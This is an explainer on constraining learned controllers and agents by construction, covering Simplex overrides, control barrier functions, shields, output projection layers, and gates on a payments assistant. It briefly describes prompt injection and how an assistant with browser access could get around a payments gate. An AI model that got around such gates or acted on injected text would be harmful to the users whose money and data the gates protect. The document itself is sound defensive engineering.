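# Constraining the outputs of safety-critical AI components by construction, and where the approach breaks down

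## What it means to constrain an AI component's output by construction

A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Examples include the neural network that sets a car's speed and the language model behind an assistant that pays bills. Engineers constrain such a component by construction when they build its output stage, or the system around it, so that an output that violates a stated rule cannot take effect, whatever the component computes. The component may still produce a forbidden command, but the command does not reach the car's brakes or the bank.

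Control engineers have worked on versions of this idea for decades. It matters more now because learned components are taking over tasks where mistakes can kill people or lose money, and the usual methods of establishing software safety work poorly on these components.

### Why a learned component is hard to assure

The difficulty is easiest to see in aviation, where regulators spell out in detail what it takes to trust a piece of software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a developer must demonstrate that a program implements its requirements and nothing else (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Much of the work is tracing each requirement to particular lines of code and each line back to a requirement, which exposes any code that no requirement calls for.

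A neural network cannot be traced to its requirements part by part. Its program code is a generic routine that multiplies and adds, much the same for a network that steers an aircraft as for one that sorts photographs. The two networks differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation standard for machine learning, contrasts ordinary source code, which traces to functional requirements, with the low-level design that a machine develops, which does not trace to them directly.

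Sources differ on why the trace breaks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that part of the reason is that traceability assumes the same input always gives the same output, and a trained network violates this assumption. That seems wrong for the networks being considered for aviation, whose weights stay fixed after training. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, European Rotorcraft Forum, September 2025) gives a better explanation, which is that such a network responds consistently to similar inputs, but its logic comes from correlations in the training data and not from requirements that a person wrote.

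Tests do not fill the gap. Developers of ordinary software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. Code that no test runs indicates a missing test or an unwanted function. In a neural network, every neuron takes part in every computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage, which makes the measure useless.

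More testing provides only limited assurance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites the European regulator's guidance for the point that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, *n* hours of testing without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Supporting the aviation figure this way would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft, and the testing would have to be repeated if the network were retrained.

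Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European agency will not at first accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, and the draft from SAE International and EUROCAE goes no higher than the level below those. Language models are even harder to test, because their input can be any text that a person or a web page supplies. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that training has the same problem, because millions of users send queries that no finite training set can cover.

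### Training, testing, verifying and constraining

Developers do four different things to make a learned component safer, and only one of them is constraint by construction.

Training a model to comply makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. This is true whether a developer penalises a driving network for near-collisions in simulation or rewards a language model for refusing improper requests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a position paper, argues that even a 5% attack success rate is too high where one success can leak a password.

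Testing samples the behaviour a component learned in training. For example, a tester might drive a car at a thousand obstacles and count the collisions. The count helps estimate the collision rate under similar conditions, but testing does not change the component.

Verifying the trained model means proving a statement about every input in some range, for instance that the network never commands acceleration when an obstacle is within ten metres. Such a proof is stronger than any number of tests, but the computation needed by Reluplex, an early solver, grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of later tools for aircraft collision avoidance that found none both complete and scalable. Anyone who retrains the network also has to prove the statement again.

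Constraining an AI component's output by construction means designing the rest of the system so that the component's errors do no damage, without proving the component itself correct. In Cofer's version, the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues state that if a filter between a controller and a vehicle always produces verifiably safe output, the whole system stays safe whichever controller is used. Engineers can then replace the controller without repeating the safety proof. The proof is usually easier as well, because the filter only has to preserve safety and can ignore comfort and speed. Cofer asks whether anyone can define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component. If not, the approach only moves the verification problem to the monitor and backup.

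Christensen and colleagues study a design in which the correctness of the output depends little on the quality of the AI component. In a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system, a table already gives the right advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, but the full-scale table exceeds the memory of current aircraft computers. The designers train a network to imitate the table, run it on every grid point, and store the right answer wherever the network errs. In operation, the system uses the stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise. A poor network requires more stored answers, but every answer on the grid is still correct. Few problems have a complete table of right answers, and the exhaustive check covers only the grid points.

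Papers commonly use "runtime monitoring" for two kinds of tool, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). One kind observes a running agent and reports violations, and the other also intervenes. Only the second kind constrains the agent. An alert raised after a payment has gone through is useful for auditing but does not stop the payment.

Training still matters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the controller behind it. If a car's network keeps steering at walls, a filter might keep the car safe, but the car would spend most of its time braking.

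### A car and a payments assistant

Suppose a neural network drives a car straight towards a stationary obstacle, and the car must stop before reaching it. A useful check has to establish whether the car can still stop, because detecting a collision comes too late to help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

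Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle in metres, *v* the speed in metres per second and *b* the deceleration under full braking. The car needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop and covers *v*²/(2*b*) metres in that time, so it can stop within the distance exactly when

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 8, the car needs 25 metres to stop. (If the two sides are equal, the car comes to rest touching the obstacle, so a designer would add a margin.) The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the inequality make up the safe set, the states from which some available action keeps the car safe from then on. This set does not depend on the neural network. Full braking keeps the car in the set because *v*² and 2*bd* both fall by 2*bv* per second, so an inequality that holds when braking starts still holds when the car stops.

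The payments assistant runs on a language model and sends money on a user's behalf. Each payment that it proposes has an amount, a recipient and sometimes a message. Three rules apply:

- The total sent to any one recipient in a day stays within a cap.
- Nothing goes out after the user revokes access.
- No personal data goes to a recipient whom the user has not approved.

Ordinary code can check the cap and the revocation. If the cap is £500 and a plumber has already received £420 today, a program adds a proposed £100 payment, gets £520 and refuses the payment. To check for revocation, it reads one stored flag.

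The personal-data rule is harder to check. A program can easily look up whether a recipient is on the approved list, but whether a message contains personal data depends on what the message means. A pattern for card numbers will catch a card number but miss "rent is late because Anna is back in hospital", which discloses a person's health without any telltale format. Such a condition is a semantic predicate, one that no simple program decides exactly. The designer could instead bar all free text to unapproved recipients, which code can check, but this cruder rule would also block a harmless "thanks".

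Payments also provide the strongest case against relying on training. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm in an agent's action lies in the relation between the authority it exercises and the authority the user granted, and that this relation is absent from the model's input text. An instruction to pay the plumber £100 reads the same before and after the user revokes access. Adding the cap and the revocation status to the input would supply the missing information, but the model would still only be likely to act on it. It would also remain open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the language model, which constrain what the system can do, than on keeping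 malicious text out.

### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable | "No recipient gets more than £500 in a day" |
| Hard constraint | A condition that the system's output always meets, as opposed to one that training only encourages | No payment above the cap leaves the system, whatever the model proposes |
| Safety property | A rule whose every violation shows after finitely many steps | "The car never hits the obstacle" |
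| Liveness property | A rule that something must eventually happen | "Every payment is eventually confirmed" |
| Gate | A check that allows, refuses or replaces a proposed action before it runs | The program that adds up the day's payments and refuses the one that breaks the cap |
| Trusted base | Everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold | The car's distance sensor, its brakes, the value of *b* and the code that compares *v*² with 2*bd* |

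The term "safety property" describes the form of a rule, whether or not the rule concerns harm. All three payment rules are safety properties, including the personal-data rule, because a single bad message violates it. A rule can therefore have the right form for a gate to enforce and still be one that ordinary code cannot check. Dantas and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any formula about the order and timing of events that an agent's plan should satisfy.

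A gate cannot enforce a liveness property, such as "every payment is eventually confirmed", by refusing outputs, because an unconfirmed payment might still be confirmed later. This limit is formalized in the theory of enforceable rules. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a violation of "confirmed within an hour" is clear once the hour is up. However, a system can satisfy all the safety properties above by doing nothing, as a parked car or an assistant that pays nobody does.

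The trusted base is easy to underestimate. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration *b* from 8 to 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, but a gate that still uses 8 will let it drive on with only 30 metres left. The proof about the safe set is still valid, but it assumes braking that the car no longer has.

### Five approaches and four disagreements

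Engineers have five main ways of keeping forbidden outputs from taking effect.

- They can override the controller: a monitor lets the network drive while the car is well inside the safe set, then hands over to a fallback controller, a simple one that engineers trust to brake.
- They can build limits into the model, shaping its output layer, or the decoder that picks a language model's next piece of text, so that it cannot produce certain outputs at all.
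- They can check an agent's actions with fixed rules, placing a gate between the assistant and the bank that compares each proposed payment with a written policy.
- They can demand a proof about effects on the world, relative to a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how actions change the environment; "guaranteed safe AI" is the broad programme here, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) classes it as a research framework.
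- They can use a learned judge, a second model that decides whether a message contains personal data, and use labelled examples to put a statistical bound on its errors.

The learned judge fits the definition of constraint by construction only loosely, because it can be wrong about any particular message. Its developers can bound only how often it errs, and that bound depends on live messages resembling the labelled ones. It is included with the other methods because fixed code is so poor at enforcing rules about meaning.

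Supporters of these approaches disagree about which rules a gate can enforce using only the past and the proposed action, and about whether anyone can write the intended behaviour down. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. A gate that perfectly enforces a badly chosen rule passes verification but fails validation. Gates can also make a system less useful. A £500 payment cap that stops a thief also blocks an honest plumber's bill for £520, and people differ widely in how they weigh a miss (a violation that gets through) against a false block (a refusal of something acceptable). Finally, supporters disagree about whether the guarantee holds in the deployed system, where brakes wear and designers may have forgotten an interface. For example, a gate on the payments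 interface does not constrain an assistant that can also open the bank's website in a browser.

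## Overriding a learned controller when a safety check fails

Engineers favour this approach because they can stop a controller from crashing a vehicle without understanding how the controller works. A safety check needs the vehicle's current state, the controller's proposed command and a model of how the vehicle moves. It doesn't use the network's weights or training data, so the network can be as complex as its designers like. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the check gets no harder as the controller grows, whereas proving properties of the network itself does.

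The Robotarium is a laboratory of small wheeled robots that anyone can program over the internet. Its operators cannot verify every submitted program, so they treat each one as a black box and filter its commands to prevent collisions. A safety system can also override a human pilot, who is even harder to verify, without a model of the pilot's brain. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

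### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, and a fallback controller that only has to keep the system safe. A switching rule decides which one acts.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, base the switching rule on what they call recoverable commands. A command is recoverable if, one time step later, the system will still be in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. At each step the system does the following:

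1. It reads the current state and the advanced controller's proposed command.
2. It predicts the state one step ahead under that command.
3. It checks whether the predicted state lies in the fallback's safe set.
4. It sends the proposed command if so, and the fallback's command if not.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in the safe set now. If the proposed command passes the check, the next state is also in the safe set. If the command fails, the fallback acts, and the designers have already proved that the fallback keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

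Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, with brakes that give 5 metres per second squared and a check that runs every half second. The network asks to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The next check is half a second away, so the car has to be able to accelerate for that long and still stop. Accelerating takes it

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

and raises its speed to 21 metres per second. Braking from there takes 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres, which makes 54.35 metres in all. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, the check allows the acceleration. At 52 metres it refuses and the fallback brakes, although the car could stop from its present speed in 40 metres. Most of the extra distance pays for the half second between checks. Checking every tenth of a second would cut the requirement from 54.35 to 42.8 metres.

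This simple rule makes the car switch repeatedly between braking and accelerating. After one second of braking, the car is doing 15 metres per second with 34.5 metres left, so the check passes and the network can accelerate again. Half a second later, the check fails again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators as well as annoy passengers. A latched design avoids it by leaving the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

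The car's safe set has a formula, but for many vehicles designers cannot find one. The methods for computing safe sets scale badly with the number of variables, and they can produce a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the whole fallback manoeuvre during operation, starting from the state that the proposed command would lead to. The system accepts the command if the manoeuvre hits nothing and ends in a permanently safe state, such as at rest. This needs more onboard computing, and long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

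### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller, which is safe but usually ends the mission. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, returns control automatically and retrains the network while the fallback drives. During this time, the network keeps generating commands, which the vehicle does not execute. Software simulates each command for a single step, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with numerical rewards) heavily penalises the unrecoverable ones. The network regains control once a simulation shows that it would not trigger the check in the near future, or once the vehicle is far enough from the edge of the safe set. The original check stays in place throughout, so a badly chosen return condition reduces performance but not safety.

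Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback used the braking-distance rule plus a margin of 0.2 metres. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They then ran the network from 1,000 starting points without any protection. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of those runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less. Some of the improvement may be specific to the obstacle layout, which never changed. An unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs is also still far too many for a network to run unprotected.

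Their other main test was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. They deliberately undertrained the network, and on its own it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. The fallback is to switch the pump off, because no controller can take back insulin already delivered. This protects the simulated patient against dangerously low blood glucose, the only hazard the guarantee covers. The safety condition leaves out high glucose, which switching the pump off does not prevent, even though the system is also supposed to stay below an upper limit.

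### Replacing proof of the fallback with runtime checks

Simplex puts the fallback controller in the trusted base, so someone has to prove it safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) state in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for building such a fallback for systems with nonlinear dynamics. Their design doesn't require the fallback to be proven safe, so it can be another neural network, even one that may be wrong.

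The fallback now proposes a complete plan instead of a single command. The plan begins with the advanced controller's command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. For the car, a plan might be "accelerate for half a second, then brake to a standstill". A decision module simulates each plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and executes its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and executes the next command of the last plan that passed. If the fallback produces nonsense half a second after the example plan passes, the car starts braking, because that is the next step in the stored plan.

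The safety theorem needs only a safe plan at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system. It would also hold for a module that rejected every plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the module never interferes if the advanced controller issues only recoverable commands and the fallback and decision module are as good as they can be.

In one case study, 12 simulated robots swapped places across a circle. The module rejected a plan ten times, but all the robots reached their destinations, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In the other, simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle using neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied them to encounters involving more.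 The module had to keep every pair at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the four-aircraft row, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed the intended routes only slightly.

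Computing time is a bigger concern than it appears from the table. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. With fifteen aircraft on one processor, it would run at under four times real time, so the module could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If the checks do not finish in time, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored plan, but the advanced controller no longer flies them. A real system of this size would need faster code or many processors.

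In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested an override with a fallback controller that was not proven safe and whose plans were not checked. They put four kinds of learned controller in a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, software computed every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. If any of these overlapped an obstacle or a wall, the fallback, an obstacle-avoiding controller, took over. In 1,440 simulated runs the car crashed 93 times. Of these crashes, 53 happened at the highest speed with controllers that imitated recorded driving. A longer look-ahead eliminated those 53, but the check still determines only whether the current command leads to a collision within the look-ahead period, not whether the fallback can still prevent one. Musau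 and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state from which every path ends in a crash.

The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs. This is weak evidence for the switching rule, because the track was narrow and the fallback did most of the driving. The learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings. Eighty runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 4%.

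### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces a bad command entirely. A control barrier function lets a filter change the command only as much as safety requires. The function, *h*, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the car, with distance *d*, speed *v* and braking *b*, a suitable choice is *h* = 2*bd* − *v*². The filter then enforces

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

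where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The simplest choice is *γh*, for some positive constant *γ*. Far inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the car cannot cross.

The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −2*v*(*b* + *u*). Substituting this into the inequality gives a limit on the command:

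*u* ≤ *γh*/(2*v*) − *b*.

The filter selects the permitted command closest to the network's output, *u*ₙₑₜ. In general, this means minimising (*u* − *u*ₙₑₜ)² subject to the inequality and the limits of the brakes and engine, which standard software does quickly. For the car, the solution is the smaller of *u*ₙₑₜ and the upper limit set by the inequality, provided the brakes can deliver it.

With *γ* = 2 per second and the same car at 20 metres per second, the acceleration limit at 60 metres from the obstacle is 5 metres per second squared, so the filter passes a request for 2 unchanged. At 52 metres the limit is 1, and the filter reduces the request from 2 to 1, where Simplex would have braked hard. At 40 metres the limit is −5, which is full braking. A smaller *γ* makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. With *γ* = 1, the car may hold its speed at 60 metres but not accelerate.

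These numbers are for a filter that updates continuously. If the car at 52 metres held the trimmed acceleration for half a second, it would need 52.15 metres to stop, 15 centimetres more than it has. A designer whose filter updates only twice a second has to add a margin or use a discrete-time version of the condition.

The method also requires a model in which the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The hard part is finding a good *h*. Setting *h* equal to the distance *d* does not work, because *d* changes at rate −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration, so the inequality would not limit the command. Mehmood and colleagues object that the optimisation may have no solution at some moment, which leaves the vehicle unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues reply in effect that a properly chosen safe set always leaves at least one permitted command. They also recommend keeping a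 backup controller, because a disturbance missing from the model can push the vehicle out of the set. If designers can bound the disturbance, for instance with a maximum wind speed, they can require the inequality to hold for every value within the bound, but the vehicle will then behave more cautiously.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning controller makes its worst mistakes while it is still learning, a problem that the methods so far do not address directly. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed using a shield, which sits between the learner and its environment and corrects unsafe actions during and after training. As Phan and colleagues describe it, software generates the shield automatically from a safety rule written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events) and from knowledge of how the system behaves.

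Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards an obstacle, and before each move it can change its speed by at most one cell per step. The software starts with every state in which the car has not crashed. It deletes each state from which every available action leads to a crash or to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, the car must move at least one cell, so the first pass deletes that state. With two free cells and a speed of 3, the car can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2, which leads to the state just deleted, so the second pass deletes this state too. The remaining states are the safe set, and the shield blocks any action that leaves it. At a speed of 3, the car needs three free cells to stop safely.

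Computing a shield requires a finite list of states and actions and a description of where each action can lead, but not the learner's goal. Listing the states is the main obstacle for physical systems. The rover in Neural Simplex has 36 state variables, including 32 distance readings, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10³⁶ states. Designers would need a much coarser description of the rover that still captured every way it could crash.

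Using a shield during training can also leave a controller unsafe without it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one set-up, a safe action replaced each unrecoverable one, and the algorithm learned only from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm received a penalty for each unrecoverable action it proposed. They then tested each controller without a shield from 1,000 starting positions. Every controller trained only on corrected actions made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, while the penalised controllers made none. This is only one simple task, but a plausible explanation is that training only on corrected actions gives the controller no signal to avoid unrecoverable ones. A developer can easily provide that signal by penalising the proposed action while still blocking it.

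### Use in aircraft

Auto GCAS is the best evidence that overrides work outside the laboratory, although it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. It is designed to prevent crashes into terrain, which account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The system is a Simplex design that continually simulates its fallback manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. It compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map and performs the manoeuvre when the path is about to enter a buffer above the ground.

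Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, and says that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carry it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither says when its count was made or how often the system failed or pulled up needlessly. Saving 11 or 12 aircraft is still a strong record for a single fixed manoeuvre. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

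The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

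The same priorities mean that Auto GCAS is not a hard constraint. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, after certain equipment failures, or when the pilot has turned it off. These exceptions seem right for a system that protects a competent human, but if an untrusted neural network were flying the aircraft, the safety guarantee would not cover any of these cases.

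There is much less evidence on learned controllers. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes Have Remy, a project in which AI software flew missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Human pilots took off, handed over control with a tablet and stood by as the fallback, ready to take it back. The article gives no figure for how often they intervened.

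Cofer describes an automatic fallback in a demonstration of aircraft taxiing. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. His team deliberately trained it badly, for instance on morning images only, and then ran it in the afternoon. Monitors based on satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors independently estimated the same position, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted a departure from the safe area. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

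### What aviation standards accept

The standard closest to this approach is F3269, which ASTM first issued in 2017. It covers unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", a term that Cofer takes to include learned components, and it describes how to monitor such a function and switch to a safe alternative. According to Cofer, the aim is a standard good enough for the US Federal Aviation Administration to let manufacturers update the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. That would be a large saving for anyone who retrains a network regularly, but the regulator has not promised to allow it. The 2017 edition follows the Simplex pattern. Hobbs and colleagues report that the next edition allows other kinds of filter, which could include control barrier functions.

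Rules for larger aircraft address the learned component itself, and both the European regulator's initial approach and the draft ARP6983 keep it out of the two highest assurance levels. An override might get around this limit by keeping the network at a lower level while the monitor, switching logic and fallback meet the higher one. Whether a regulator would accept this depends on whether those parts are independent of the network and simple enough to verify by established methods. Black-Box Simplex is harder to fit into this scheme than the original Simplex because it replaces a small, proven fallback with a large simulation that has to be correct and finish on time.

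### The need for a safe set and a fallback

All these methods require someone to define which states are safe, using quantities the system can measure. Distance and speed are easy to measure, but no sensor measures considerate driving, so no override can enforce it. Even with measurable quantities, the safe set is reliable only if assumptions such as the braking value are accurate.

Override systems also need a safe action to be available at every moment. A car can usually stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle if it has clear airspace and fuel. Control barrier functions do not strictly require a separate fallback controller, but they have a similar requirement that every safe state permit at least one command. The requirement is hardest to meet when a system faces several hazards. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A system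 that deals with the most urgent threat first will pull up, and may then cross the airspace boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it costs more to develop, and sometimes no such manoeuvre exists.

If a simple controller can do the whole job, Hobbs and colleagues advise against an override, because the extra parts can fail. An override is most useful where the task is hard but staying safe is easy, as with a car that needs a neural network to drive through a city but only its brakes to stop. It helps much less where staying safe takes as much skill as the task, as with a robot surgeon that cannot make the patient safe by stopping halfway through an operation.

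## Building limits into a model's output layer or decoder

An override has to detect a bad command and then find a safe replacement. Engineers can avoid both tasks by building the component so that it cannot output the bad command. If a car's network ends in a function that maps every number into the range from −5 to 2, the network cannot output an acceleration above 2 metres per second squared. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that standard parts of neural networks already impose simple limits of this kind. A sigmoid keeps an output between fixed bounds, and a softmax makes a set of outputs non-negative, with a sum of 1.

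A built-in limit does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds from the first step of training and, unlike a proof about a trained network, survives every retraining. Training with the limit in place also lets the network learn to do its job well within it. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot with its safety limits in place, and it arrived near its goal without a collision. When they added the limits only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. This is only one simulated task, but a plausible explanation is that a network trained without a limit does not learn to plan around it.

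Fixed output ranges are seldom enough. A car's safe acceleration, for example, depends on its speed and its distance from the obstacle, so the limit has to change with the input. A good method has to enforce these limits while still letting the network learn any function that satisfies them.

### Projection layers

A projection layer is a final layer that moves a forbidden output to a permitted one, often the nearest. Suppose a network sets the power of two motors, *y*₁ and *y*₂ kilowatts, and their shared supply delivers at most 4. The limit is *y*₁ + *y*₂ ≤ 4. If the raw output is (3, 2), the motors would need 5 kilowatts, which is 1 too many. The nearest permitted point takes half the excess from each motor and gives (2.5, 1.5). For any single limit of the form *a*·*y* ≤ *b*, where *a* is a list of weights, the formula is

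*y* − *a* × max(0, *a*·*y* − *b*) / ‖*a*‖².

Here *a* = (1, 1), the excess is 1 and ‖*a*‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts ½ from each output. If the raw output is already within the limit, the layer changes nothing.

A control barrier filter applies the same idea to the car's acceleration. Unlike the filter, a projection layer is part of the network during training. Training involves calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the final error, and this calculation can include the layer because the layer is a formula.

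HardNet extends the formula to several affine limits (limits on weighted sums of the outputs) at once. The weights and thresholds may depend on the input, so the supply limit could fall when the battery is hot. For each limit that the raw output breaks, HardNet moves the weighted sum exactly to the threshold, and it leaves the other weighted sums unchanged. The result is not always the nearest permitted point. If the second motor also has a limit of 3 kilowatts, HardNet keeps *y*₂ at 2 and turns (3, 2) into (2, 2), although (2.5, 1.5) is also permitted and is closer.

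Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, networks with this layer can do the same for every function in the class that obeys the limits. The layer can magnify the network's error only by a bounded factor, so a small enough error before the layer is still small after it. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

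HardNet violated no limits in any of its three tests:

- In a curve-fitting task, its mean squared error was 0.16, against 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one that training penalised for violations. The training points covered only the middle of the range, so some of the improvement came from the limits themselves, which supplied information about the rest.
- On optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, it came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's result and took 7 milliseconds where the solver took 1,182.
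- In a steering task with two obstacles, its average cost was 519. A control barrier filter around a controller that ignored obstacles cost 948. A network trained with penalties cost only 480 but broke the safety limits.

Built-in limits look better than filters in the steering result, but the comparison is uneven because only HardNet's controller was trained on the task.

### Wider classes of limits

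HardNet's guarantee requires the limits to be independent, so there can be no more limits than outputs (a lower and an upper bound on the same sum count as one limit). The two motors break this condition if neither may run below zero, because there are then three limits on two outputs.

CAffNet accepts any number of affine limits. For each combination of limits, it finds a point where all of them hold with equality. It discards every point that breaks another limit and outputs the remaining point closest to the raw output. For a raw output of (6, −1), enforcing only the supply limit gives (5.5, −1.5), which is still negative for the second motor. Enforcing only *y*₂ ≥ 0 gives (6, 0), which still overloads the supply. Enforcing both gives (4, 0), the closest point that passes. If a limit leaves a choice of points, such as any point along an edge, a second trained component helps choose among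 them.

With *m* limits, CAffNet can try up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations, or about a million for 20 limits. On 1,000 small problems with five outputs, it took 1.3 seconds and HardNet took under 2 milliseconds. HardNet violated almost every equality constraint, though Zhao and colleagues had deliberately set more limits than it can handle. A lighter version of CAffNet that tries fewer combinations got the same results in roughly half the time. In the robot task, CAffNet's cost was nearly twice HardNet's, but HardNet's robot hit obstacles.

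Many limits are not affine. For example, a cap on total force, such as *y*₁² + *y*₂² ≤ 9, has a curved boundary. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles any convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. It describes the set as the overlap of two simpler sets and projects onto each in turn, with corrections that steer the result towards the nearest point in the overlap. Reaching that point exactly could take infinitely many rounds, and a real system has to stop after a fixed number, so inequalities hold only to a tolerance, though equality constraints hold exactly. In a small demonstration, all 1,000 outputs were within 0.001 of satisfying their constraints.

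Πnet is fast on large problems. It solved a problem with 1,000 variables in 6 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds for a conventional solver, and a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.28 seconds, compared with about three hours. The solver was faster on small convex problems, so a designer with such a problem may not need a network.

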